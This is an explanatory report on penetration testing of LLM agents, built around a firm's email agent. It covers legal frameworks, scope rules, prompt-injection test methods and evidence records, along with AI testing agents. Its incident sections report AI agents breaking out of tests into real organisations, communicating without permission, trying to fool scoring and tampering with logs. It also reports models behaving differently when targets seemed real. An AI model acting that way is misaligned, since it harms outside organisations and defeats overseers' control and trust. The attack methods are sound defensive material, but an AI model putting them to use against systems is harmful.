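Lawyers should check the plan too. The contract with the testers has to state who pays for accidental damage and what the testers must keep confidential. Management and the leader of the test team then sign the rules of engagement. At the example firm, the head of customer service owns the lookup tool but not the refund tool, so her signature alone wouldn't be enough.

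### Researchers without a contract

Some people look for flaws without being hired to. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice had already announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

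In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes, introduced a similar framework for AI called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts a safe harbor declares good-faith research authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. The AI framework also covers research into unintended behaviour and outputs, which may not involve breaking into anything.

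The promise binds only the organisation that makes it. If the example firm made one, a researcher who attacked its agent would still have no promise from the model provider or the payment service. The Justice Department's policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or prosecutions in other countries.

Researchers also have to stay within the definition of good faith. IBM (2025) requires them to access a computer only to test or investigate a flaw, to avoid harm, and to use what they learn mainly to improve security. HackerOne excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. A researcher would have a good case after opening two accounts with the example firm and getting the agent to send one account's data to the other, but not after downloading 10,000 strangers' records to demonstrate the same flaw.

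### Who has to test, and from when

A duty to be secure concerns the condition of a system, while a duty to test concerns what its owner does. A company that tests diligently but leaves a serious flaw unrepaired can still break a duty to be secure, and a company that never tests breaks a duty to test even if its system is well protected.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity but doesn't prescribe a penetration test. Article 9 requires testing before these systems go on the market, though it leaves the method largely open. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into products.

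Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and explicitly requires their providers to conduct and document adversarial testing (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The testers can be internal or independent and external (European Commission, *Recital 114*). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for older models (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). The security requirements in Articles 15 and 55 are not always clear, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both.

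The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes furthest towards requiring a real penetration test. It has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Firms that regulators select must normally undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers imitate attackers who are likely to target that particular firm, and they work on live systems. If a bank uses an AI agent in one of the functions under test, it therefore can't test only a copy of the agent.

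Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

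The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Its audit clause doesn't mention penetration testing. But developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that promises penetration tests in its framework would have to carry them out, and the auditor could check that it did.

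| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate cybersecurity | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| DORA | Financial firms selected by regulators | Threat-led penetration testing | 17 January 2025 |
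| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit of compliance | 1 January 2028 |

The example firm's email agent probably falls under none of these rules, although the firm's payment service may be subject to DORA. If the agent began to decide which customers could buy on credit, the firm would have to check whether the agent had become a high-risk system. Because the firm is a European business with customer records, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires it to protect those records with security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing of its safeguards where appropriate.

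Voluntary standards can provide some of the detail. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including security testing. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a draft in December 2025, helps organisations set priorities for securing AI. Either can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract.

A certificate for an older security standard is weak evidence that anyone has tested the agent by attacking it. NIST SP 800-53 includes penetration testing and ISO 27001 requires organisations to treat the risks they identify, but neither requires a firm to consider prompt injection, so a buyer should ask what the tests behind a certificate covered. The master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026) overstates the gap when it claims that these two standards and SOC 2, all widely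 used, don't cover weaknesses such as prompt injection.

### A scope statement for the example firm

The firm sets up a separate email domain for the test. The testers' mailboxes are in this domain too, so a stolen record can reach the supposed attacker without leaving it. The mail server rejects every other recipient, whatever the model produces. The firm and the testers agree on the following:

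1. Question: can a stranger who only sends email make the agent disclose another customer's record or refund an order that doesn't exist?
2. In scope: a new copy of the email agent, with the same model version, system prompt, tool code and permissions as the live agent. It holds 2,000 made-up customer records.
3. Out of scope: the live agent, the spring test copy, the host's and model provider's own systems, and every other company's systems. The testers may not flood any service with traffic.
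4. Limits: no mail leaves the test domain. The agent can open only imitation web pages and invented documents, and the refund tool pays no money.
5. Knowledge: the testers receive only the agent's email address for the first two days, then the system prompt, tool list and data-flow drawing.
6. Dates: 1 to 12 February 2027, on working days from 9:00 to 17:00.
7. Completion: the test ends after 500 attempts or on the last day, whichever comes first. A success doesn't end it.
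8. Emergency stop: the testers stop if mail leaves the domain, real customer data appears, the model bill passes 300 euros or they find a real intruder. Only the lead developer or her deputy may restart the test.
9. Contacts: the lead developer, the test leader and their deputies exchange mobile numbers. One person on each side is reachable throughout testing hours.
10. Data: the testers encrypt their records, give the firm all attack texts and results, and delete their own copies 30 days after the final report.
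11. Permission: the managing director and the test leader sign this statement. The server host's current terms and the model provider's written consent are attached, and testing can't begin without them.

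## Carrying out the test and recording evidence

The testers may attack a copy of the example firm's agent by email from 1 February 2027. In January, the firm's own staff should look for ordinary security flaws, because an attacker who finds a database password doesn't need to deceive a model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want to broaden the definition of penetration for AI systems, but they expect ordinary break-ins to remain the most important way into many such systems.

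### Ordinary checks first

| Check | What the example firm's staff do |
|---|---|
| Logins | Try default passwords, and call each service without logging in |
| Permissions | Use the copy's accounts directly to request things they shouldn't get, such as a refund of 501 euros |
| Exposed services | Scan the firm's own addresses from outside, including the forgotten test copy from the spring |
| Secrets | Search code, settings files, logs and the system prompt for passwords and keys |
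| Dependencies | List every package and compare its version with known flaws, starting with the PDF program |

These checks take little effort and usually produce the same result each time. One request can show that a server accepts a default password, whereas an attack on a model may work only once in fifty tries. The checks also catch mistakes in the copy's permissions before they distort the later test.

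The table includes the system prompt because developers sometimes put keys in the prompt. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover this hidden text, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

Some ordinary flaws appear only when a model is involved. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the risk-consulting firm Kroll, describes a health-insurance app that generated a personal guide for each user. Kroll's testers got the app to produce a guide containing malicious code, which might have let an attacker steal health data. Web developers have long known not to run code in text from strangers, but they may forget to apply the same rule to text from their own model.

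### What counts as a penetration

Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose defining an AI system as penetrated if an attacker can feasibly make it violate an operational objective under a stated threat model. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system should maintain even under attack. The threat model is a description of what the attacker can reach, know and do.

A wrong answer that no attacker caused is an ordinary error, not a security failure. An attack that requires altering the model's weights doesn't count as a security failure either if the attacker in the threat model has only an email account.

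Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the six-step method with an assistant for security analysts. The assistant summarises alerts about possible break-ins, looks up background information and recommends how seriously to take each alert.

1. Define the objectives. The assistant must not downgrade or close a serious alert without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
2. Map the behaviour that affects them, such as the assistant's summaries, severity ratings and changes to the analysts' case files.
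3. Identify how an attacker could influence that behaviour. An outsider has no login, but he writes the web pages, file names and email headers that the assistant reads when it investigates his own attack.
4. Define failure beforehand. The assistant fails if, for instance, it rates a serious alert too low to reach an analyst or omits signs of a break-in from its summary.
5. Run the scenarios. The testers first process a known alert without any attack text, to confirm that the assistant rates it as serious. They then plant text on a web page telling automated systems to treat such alerts as false alarms, and process the same alert repeatedly.
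6. Report how the attacker's text led to the failure, how often it did so and under what conditions.

If the assistant downgrades the alert, the attacker has hidden a break-in without touching the analysts' computers. Requiring human approval may not prevent this. The assistant in the example already needs an analyst's approval for destructive actions, but the analyst relies partly on a summary the assistant wrote.

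This arguably stretches the word "penetration", which usually means getting into something. A manager who reads that testers "penetrated" the agent may think they got into the server. The definition also depends on which operational objectives the owner writes down. If the example firm included politeness, a stranger who provoked a rude reply would count as having penetrated the system.

Testers of ordinary online shops already report flaws that can be exploited without breaking into a server, such as a discount code that works twice. Similarly, Kroll says its testers got past a content filter at an online pharmacy and made an assistant give inaccurate information about drugs. The pharmacy would need to fix that whatever the testers called it. A wider definition that includes such flaws is useful as long as the firm chooses a few serious objectives before the test and the report states clearly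 whether anyone broke in.

It is less clear how well the method works. Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no measurements from using it, and the security assistant is only an illustration. They also leave open how many trials are enough and how to score a finding's severity. Nobody has yet shown that testers who follow the six steps find more than equally skilled testers who don't.

### Three hundred emails

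The example firm's objective is that no customer record leaves the firm without an employee's approval. The agent may still write to a customer about her own order, so a disclosure counts as a violation only if the record belongs to someone other than the sender. The attacker can send email and knows the victim's email address, perhaps from an old leak, but has no login.

To let software check whether an attempt succeeded, the testers give 300 of the copy's 2,000 invented customers a marker each, consisting of a street name and an order number that appear nowhere else. Each attempt is one email targeting a different marked customer, and it succeeds if that customer's marker arrives in the tester's mailbox. Without markers, a tester might mistake an address the model made up for a stolen one. An automatic search could miss a marker that the agent had translated or shortened, so a tester also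 reads every email the agent sent after opening a target's record.

The testers begin with 20 ordinary complaints, and the agent answers them without leaking anything. They then send 30 attack emails a day for ten days, each worded differently. They also make 20 attempts a day for the refund question, which brings the total to the 500 attempts in the scope statement. Before each attempt, a script starts a new session and restores the copy to the same saved state, including the invented notes in its memory.

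Six of the 300 attempts (2 per cent) succeed, though the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. One success comes from the 60 emails sent before the testers saw the system prompt, and five from the 240 sent afterwards. The testers resend the six successful texts to see how reliably each works, but count these repeats separately because including texts already known to work would inflate the rate.

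### The evidence record

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the minimum evidence that a report should contain. For the six leaks, the testers could fill it in like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A stranger who can only send email can make the agent send him another customer's record |
| Objective violated | No customer record leaves without an employee's approval |
| Attacker | Can send email and knows the victim's email address; has no login |
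| Model version | The provider's version of 11 January 2027 in all 300 attempts |
| Settings | System prompt 14, the live agent's sampling settings (which control how much its output varies), the same saved memory |
| Permissions | Lookup tool: all 2,000 records. Mail tool: any address in the test domain. No approval step |
| Tool log | The agent opened the target's record in 15 attempts and sent it in 6 |
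| Count | 6 leaks in 300 attempts; none in 20 ordinary emails |
| Impact | One record per success; the live agent's account can read 200,000 |
| Repair | The mail tool's code sends a record only to the address on file and holds anything else for an employee |

The testers attach the exact emails, the agent's context for each attempt and the full tool log, because the developers couldn't tell what to change from a finding as vague as "The model was fooled".

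In the nine attempts where the agent opened the target's record but didn't send it, the email influenced the agent but didn't cause it to violate the objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this behavioural susceptibility and distinguish it from confirmed penetration. They also have a category for attacks that work only under particular settings or permissions. At the example firm, the nine near misses suggest that the developers should restrict the lookup tool as well as the mail tool.

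Published cases seldom include this much detail. In one of Kroll's tests, a retailer's AI system checked pictures of receipts uploaded by customers and either paid the refund or passed the case to an employee. The testers laid text over a picture, and the system approved the refund immediately. Kroll doesn't say how many attempts this took or which model the retailer used. The case shows the example firm, whose agent also reads receipts, that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. Kroll says it often finds prompt injection and that it completed more than 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025, but it sells such assessments, and its clients aren't a random sample of companies.

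### Checking coverage against published lists

A test built around one question can miss whole kinds of attack, and published lists help testers notice what they have left out. OWASP (2026) released its latest Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications on 3 August. The previous ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the changes by the security company Invicti.

| Entry in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Does the example firm's February test cover it? |
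|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1 | Yes, by email |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Yes, for customer records |
| 3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom than the task needs) | 6 | Partly, through the mail and refund tools |
| 4. Supply chain | 3 | No, apart from the January check of packages |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4 | No, the firm can't inspect its rented model's training data |
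| 6. Unbounded consumption (excessive use of computing) | 10 | No, the testers may not flood any service |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | No, though testers report false answers they notice |
| 8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of the system prompt and similar text) | 7, as system prompt leakage | Partly, through the January search for secrets |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search behind RAG and memory) | 8 | No |
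| 10. Improper output handling (passing the model's text to other software unchecked) | 5 | No |

The firm has a reason for most of these gaps, but it probably overlooked one shown in the table. If employees read the agent's emails in a web page, somebody should check whether an email can run code in that page. The guide in Kroll's insurance case might have run code this way.

Earlier editions of the list relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, according to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and could classify 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

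The two sources differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom of the practitioners' ranking and near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth place to seventh. Prompt injection kept first place, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low incident count to companies working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice the attacks or attackers rarely tried them. Prompt injection's first place therefore mainly reflects what practitioners believe. The example firm should use the list to look for gaps and its own estimates to decide what to test first.

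The LLM list treats the model as one component of an application. OWASP has a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced with these entries:

- hijacking of the agent's goal
- misuse of its tools
- abuse of identities and privileges
- supply-chain weaknesses
- unexpected execution of code
- poisoning of memory and context
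- insecure communication between agents
- failures that spread from one system to another
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents, which act against their owners' intentions without an attacker

For the memory entry, the 300-email test can't detect an attack that plants a false note in one email and uses it in the next, because the script restores the agent's memory before every attempt. To test for this, the testers would need a second scenario with two or more emails per attempt and a separate count. The entry on communication between agents doesn't apply, since the firm has only one agent handling its email.

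*ATLAS* (2026), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is more detailed. It catalogues attackers' methods in the same way as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. EC-Council, a training body, counts 170 techniques in ATLAS, grouped under 16 tactics, and 57 case studies. If the testers label each attempt with its ATLAS technique, the next team can see what they tried without reading 500 emails.

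No one could try 170 techniques properly in ten days, and many don't apply to a rented model. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a rating for the evidence behind each technique, in which "feasible" means the technique has worked in research. Cunningham (2026) reports that testers can now filter ATLAS by this rating, so those with little time can start with techniques that have been used outside research.

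None of these lists defines when an attack on a particular system has succeeded. Unless someone has decided what counts as a leak, the firm could learn nothing useful even from a test that covers every entry.

### Manual testing and automated tools

At ten minutes per attempt, including resetting the copy and checking the mailbox, 300 attempts would take one person 50 hours. A tool can do the repetitive part much faster. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, takes attack texts from a collection or has a model write them, sends them to the target, scores the replies and logs everything. It can also continue a conversation and adapt each message to the previous reply.

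The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) finds PyRIT strong at automation, logging and exact repetition. For the example firm, PyRIT's main weakness is that it isn't designed to run or control real agents. It evaluates a model's text and can't detect whether the agent called a tool. The evaluation used the old GPT-4 model, but this limitation comes from PyRIT's design and would remain with a newer model.

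If the agent replies "I have sent you the record" without sending anything, PyRIT could therefore count a leak that never happened. Missing a real harmful action is worse. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, models often hid a harmful action from the user, and a tool that read only the final reply could have scored those attempts as safe. The testers can avoid both errors by letting PyRIT write and send the emails while their own software checks the tool log and the mailbox for markers. This setup needs a custom connection to the agent, and the Cloud Security Alliance warns that such connections take considerable engineering effort.

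PyRIT also needs an expert to choose the attacks and investigate the results. Many models refuse to write attack texts, and the models that score the replies vary in quality. The tool doesn't test for network break-ins or ways around a login, so it can't replace the January checks.

A person is better than a tool at finding an attack that depends on how a business works, such as text written on the picture of a receipt. The example firm's testers could explore by hand for the first two days, then use a tool to vary and repeat the most promising ideas. They should still read some of the failed attempts, because 50 failures in a row may only mean that the test mailbox was full.

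### Mistakes that distort the result

Testing the model without its tools can overstate or understate the risk. A request for a 5,000-euro refund looks alarming in a chat window, even though the refund tool would reject it. A model without access to records may seem harmless because it has nothing to leak.

Another mistake is to count every bad reply as a breach. Suppose 40 of the 294 unsuccessful emails produced a rude or absurd answer. Adding them to the six leaks would give 46 "successes", or 15 per cent, and management might think the agent gives away customer records seven or eight times as often as it does. The testers should report these replies separately, since the firm may still want to fix them.

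The provider may also update the model during the test without the testers noticing. If all six leaks had occurred in the first 150 attempts and an update had then stopped them, the overall rate of 2 per cent would describe neither version, because the older model would have leaked in 4 per cent of attempts and the newer one in none. Even if the provider has agreed to keep the version fixed, the testers should record the version for every attempt and send the same few emails each morning to check whether the agent's behaviour has changed. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that changes to prompts, documents, tools, permissions or memory can also make a test out of date.

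Leftovers from earlier attempts are harder to spot. If email 12 leaves a note in memory that the sender is an employee and the script fails to delete it, email 13 may succeed because of that note. A note that the sender is a fraudster could make every later attempt fail. An email that the agent sends late can also arrive during the next attempt and be counted as that attempt's success. Because each attempt has its own marker, the testers would see that the record belonged to an earlier target and could correct the count.

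## Using AI agents as testers

A toolkit such as PyRIT repeats and varies attacks that its users have chosen, while an AI testing agent makes more of the choices itself. It examines a target, decides what to try, runs the attack and uses the result to choose the next one. Such agents can search a large network cheaply, but during tests in 2026 some of them also broke into organisations that were not part of the test.

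### How a testing agent works

Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, describe the simplest designs as a loop run by a single model. On a copy of the example firm's server, one round might go like this:

1. Observe: the agent reads the output of a scan, which lists the two-year-old PDF program.
2. Plan: the model recalls a known flaw in that version and proposes an attack.
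3. Act: the software around the model runs the command.
4. Check: the agent looks for evidence that the attack worked, then starts again with what it has learned.

Larger systems divide this work among several agents, with a supervisor that assigns tasks. Systems also differ in how much they leave to people. In PentestGPT, an early system, a person approves each command before it runs, while HackSynth runs commands without approval. Even then, people have to choose the targets, watch the run and decide which findings are real.

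A testing agent can lose evidence during a long run. *Agentic Security: A Systematization of Tools, Failure Modes, and Design Laws* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose early findings had dropped out of its context. The agent's final report contradicted its own evidence and discussed files it had never opened. In the paper's example, the context holds 200,000 tokens, the standing instructions take up 12,000 and each phase of the test adds 28,000. That leaves room for 188,000 ÷ 28,000 = 6.7 phases, so the agent starts losing evidence in the seventh. If it stores the evidence elsewhere and keeps only a 1,500-token summary of each phase, the context has room for 125 phases.

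### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents and ten security professionals the same task on a research university's live computer-science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals received student-level accounts and $2,000 each, and worked for up to ten hours.

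The researchers tested six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, which has a supervisor, a varying number of sub-agents and a module that checks findings before submitting them. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined several models. The score added points for how severe each flaw was and how much technical skill it took to find and exploit.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
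|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It came third by number of valid findings, as one professional it outscored had found more, 13, but lost points for choosing technically easier flaws. The software around the model mattered a great deal, as GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS but only two when run in Codex. Three of the other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

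ARTEMIS's clearest weakness was false alarms. Of the 22 findings its two versions submitted, 7 were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found using one. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers couldn't load the page.

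The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost 18 dollars an hour, which Lin and colleagues compare with 60 for a professional, and finished in the middle of the field. The version that came second cost 59 dollars an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes pay for the person who watched the agent throughout. At 60 dollars an hour, that person would raise the cost of the GPT-5 version to 78 dollars an hour. Somebody also has to check the findings. At the same rate and an hour each, checking 11 findings would cost 660 dollars, more than twice the 291 dollars that the GPT-5 version's 16-hour run cost.

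The study is small, and its authors built one of the competitors and designed the scoring. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether an agent could avoid detection. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. ARTEMIS was looking for ordinary flaws in an ordinary network, so the example firm can't infer from ARTEMIS's score that a testing agent would find the emails that make a customer-service agent leak records.

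### Simulated networks and contests

The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 network exercises used simulated networks, where a careless command can't cut off a real user. Organisers can also give every model the same starting point, which is difficult on a live network that changes daily.

Simulations mainly leave out people. Lin and colleagues note that real break-ins often depend on reused passwords, deceived employees and combinations of careless settings, and that many existing tests lack the size and noise of a live system. If a simulated network has no staff reading the logs, an agent can make thousands of clumsy attempts without anyone shutting it out. The example firm should therefore treat a good result on a simulated network as evidence that an agent can connect the steps of an attack, not as a forecast of how it would do against an alert IT department.

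Contests are less realistic. In a capture-the-flag task, an agent succeeds if it retrieves hidden text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that such tasks tend to overestimate what agents can do elsewhere. Developers now train agents on the same kinds of contest they use to measure them, so a higher score may partly reflect practice. One benchmark in the survey, CTFusion, detected 71 cases of memorised answers, and the success rate dropped by 29 per cent once its developers removed them.

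He and colleagues name three connected weaknesses in the field: unreliable evaluation, poor performance on multi-stage attacks, and a shortage of good training data. The second is the most relevant to a buyer. On PentestEval, a 2025 benchmark of 346 tasks from separate stages of a penetration test, the average score was 0.41, and agents did worst at deciding what to do next. That result is old for this field, and the incidents at OpenAI described below suggest that some newer agents have far less trouble with long attacks.

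### Why the tester is itself exposed

A testing agent reads whatever its target sends back, such as error messages, file names and web pages. An attacker who already controls the target can write some of that text. For example, an intruder on the example firm's forgotten test copy could leave a note in a log file saying that the scope now includes another company's server. An agent that believed the note would attack that server on the firm's behalf.

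This is the same indirect prompt injection that threatens the email agent, but the tester's scanners and attack programs are more dangerous than the email agent's ability to refund 500 euros. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath argue that the usual safeguards don't suit this kind of agent, because developers designed them for chatbots that produce only text, work under human supervision and receive trusted input.

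Instructing an agent to stay in scope is weak protection. Noumi and colleagues argue that ordinary software must check every command before it runs, because a prompt can't filter what a system executes and stops working if hostile text persuades the model to ignore it. Refusals aren't dependable either. Claude Code refused the task Lin and colleagues gave it, but ARTEMIS, which used the same model, never refused.

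### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Tests can also go wrong when no attacker interferes. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, to decide what safeguards they needed before release. The agents went beyond the limits of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the number of servers at 41 and adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. International Business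 Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests.

The break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed it and announced it on the 16th. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to the break-in on the 20th, nine days after the break-in began. A team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and on 27 June staff looked into another alert and let the test continue.

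OpenAI admits that it ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to released products, and that the people handling an incident in early July didn't know what the other team had seen. It had software for monitoring the models' written reasoning but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company has since tuned its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

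The design of the test contributed too. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents seldom gave up. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the week of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Forlini reports that they counted about 1,200 agents exchanging some 70,000 messages without permission, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't include the check they were trying to evade.

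### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had caused the incidents, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison, 2026). The first incident therefore took about three months to discover.

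Claude models breached three real organisations while Anthropic was measuring their hacking skills in what it believed were isolated, fictional environments. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, and notes that they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

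Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, attributes the incidents to a wrong setting that left internet access open after a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The error was more ordinary than OpenAI's because an important control was missing, whereas OpenAI's agents got past controls. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a short trial would almost certainly have looked safe. Valverde adds that Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations and notified the three organisations.

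Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, misled the public about their safety, and so violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed a community or a considerable number of people. The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

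The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 incidents public. International Business Times UK stresses that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an agent that went beyond its limits on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

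OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November.

### Rules for the example firm

Suppose the firm uses an agent for its second test, which starts from a compromised component on a copy of the server. The ordinary rules about scope and permission still apply, but the agent needs extra limits.

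The machine where the agent runs its commands should have no route to any outside system. The agent's model runs on a provider's servers, so one connection is necessary, but a separate control program can make that connection and use it only for the model's input and output. The same program can reject any command aimed at an address that isn't on the approved list. Developers should install the agent's tools beforehand so that it doesn't need to download anything. On the morning of the test, someone should try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. This check takes a minute and might well have caught the wrong setting in Anthropic's tests.

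Every credential the agent can reach should be created only for the test, give access only to made-up records, and expire on the last day of the test. The firm should assume that the agent will use any credential it finds, including one a developer left in a settings file.

Somebody must watch the agent while it works. In the ARTEMIS study, one person followed the agent's actions and another, from the IT department, watched the network. But a person can't read everything a fast agent does. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly two and a half a minute. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. At that pace, the agents would take about 73 more actions in 30 minutes. The firm's control program should therefore pause the agent automatically when it tries to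 leave the approved list, and let a person decide whether to resume.

The agent must not be able to change its own logs, so the firm should write them to a machine the agent can't reach. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had put considerable effort into tampering with records of their actions.

Lin and colleagues had three independent ways to stop ARTEMIS: ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The example firm should rehearse each method before the test and confirm that it also stops all the sub-agents. The firm should also limit time and spending, and tell the agent that "I found no way in" is an acceptable result. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

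Finally, the firm should tell the server host and the model provider when the agent will run and whom to call. It also needs contact details for the courier, the supplier and the payment service, which are not part of the test. If the agent reaches one of them anyway, the firm should call that company at once and hand over the relevant logs, because the company may not have noticed.

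## What the results show and what they do not

Six of the testers' 300 emails made the copy of the example firm's agent send them another customer's record, a success rate of 2 per cent. Another 300 emails of the same kind might have produced three leaks or ten. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. For 6 successes in 300, the range is about 0.9 to 4.3 per cent.

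The firm can now replace the guess of 5 per cent in its threat assessment. The other assumptions in the table, 40 attempts a year and 300,000 euros per leak, stay the same.

| Success rate | Expected loss a year | Chance of at least one leak a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, lower limit | €108,000 | 30% |
| 2%, measured | €240,000 | 55% |
| 4.3%, upper limit | €516,000 | 83% |

At the measured rate, the expected loss falls from 600,000 to 240,000 euros, and the chance of at least one leak falls from 87 to 55 per cent.

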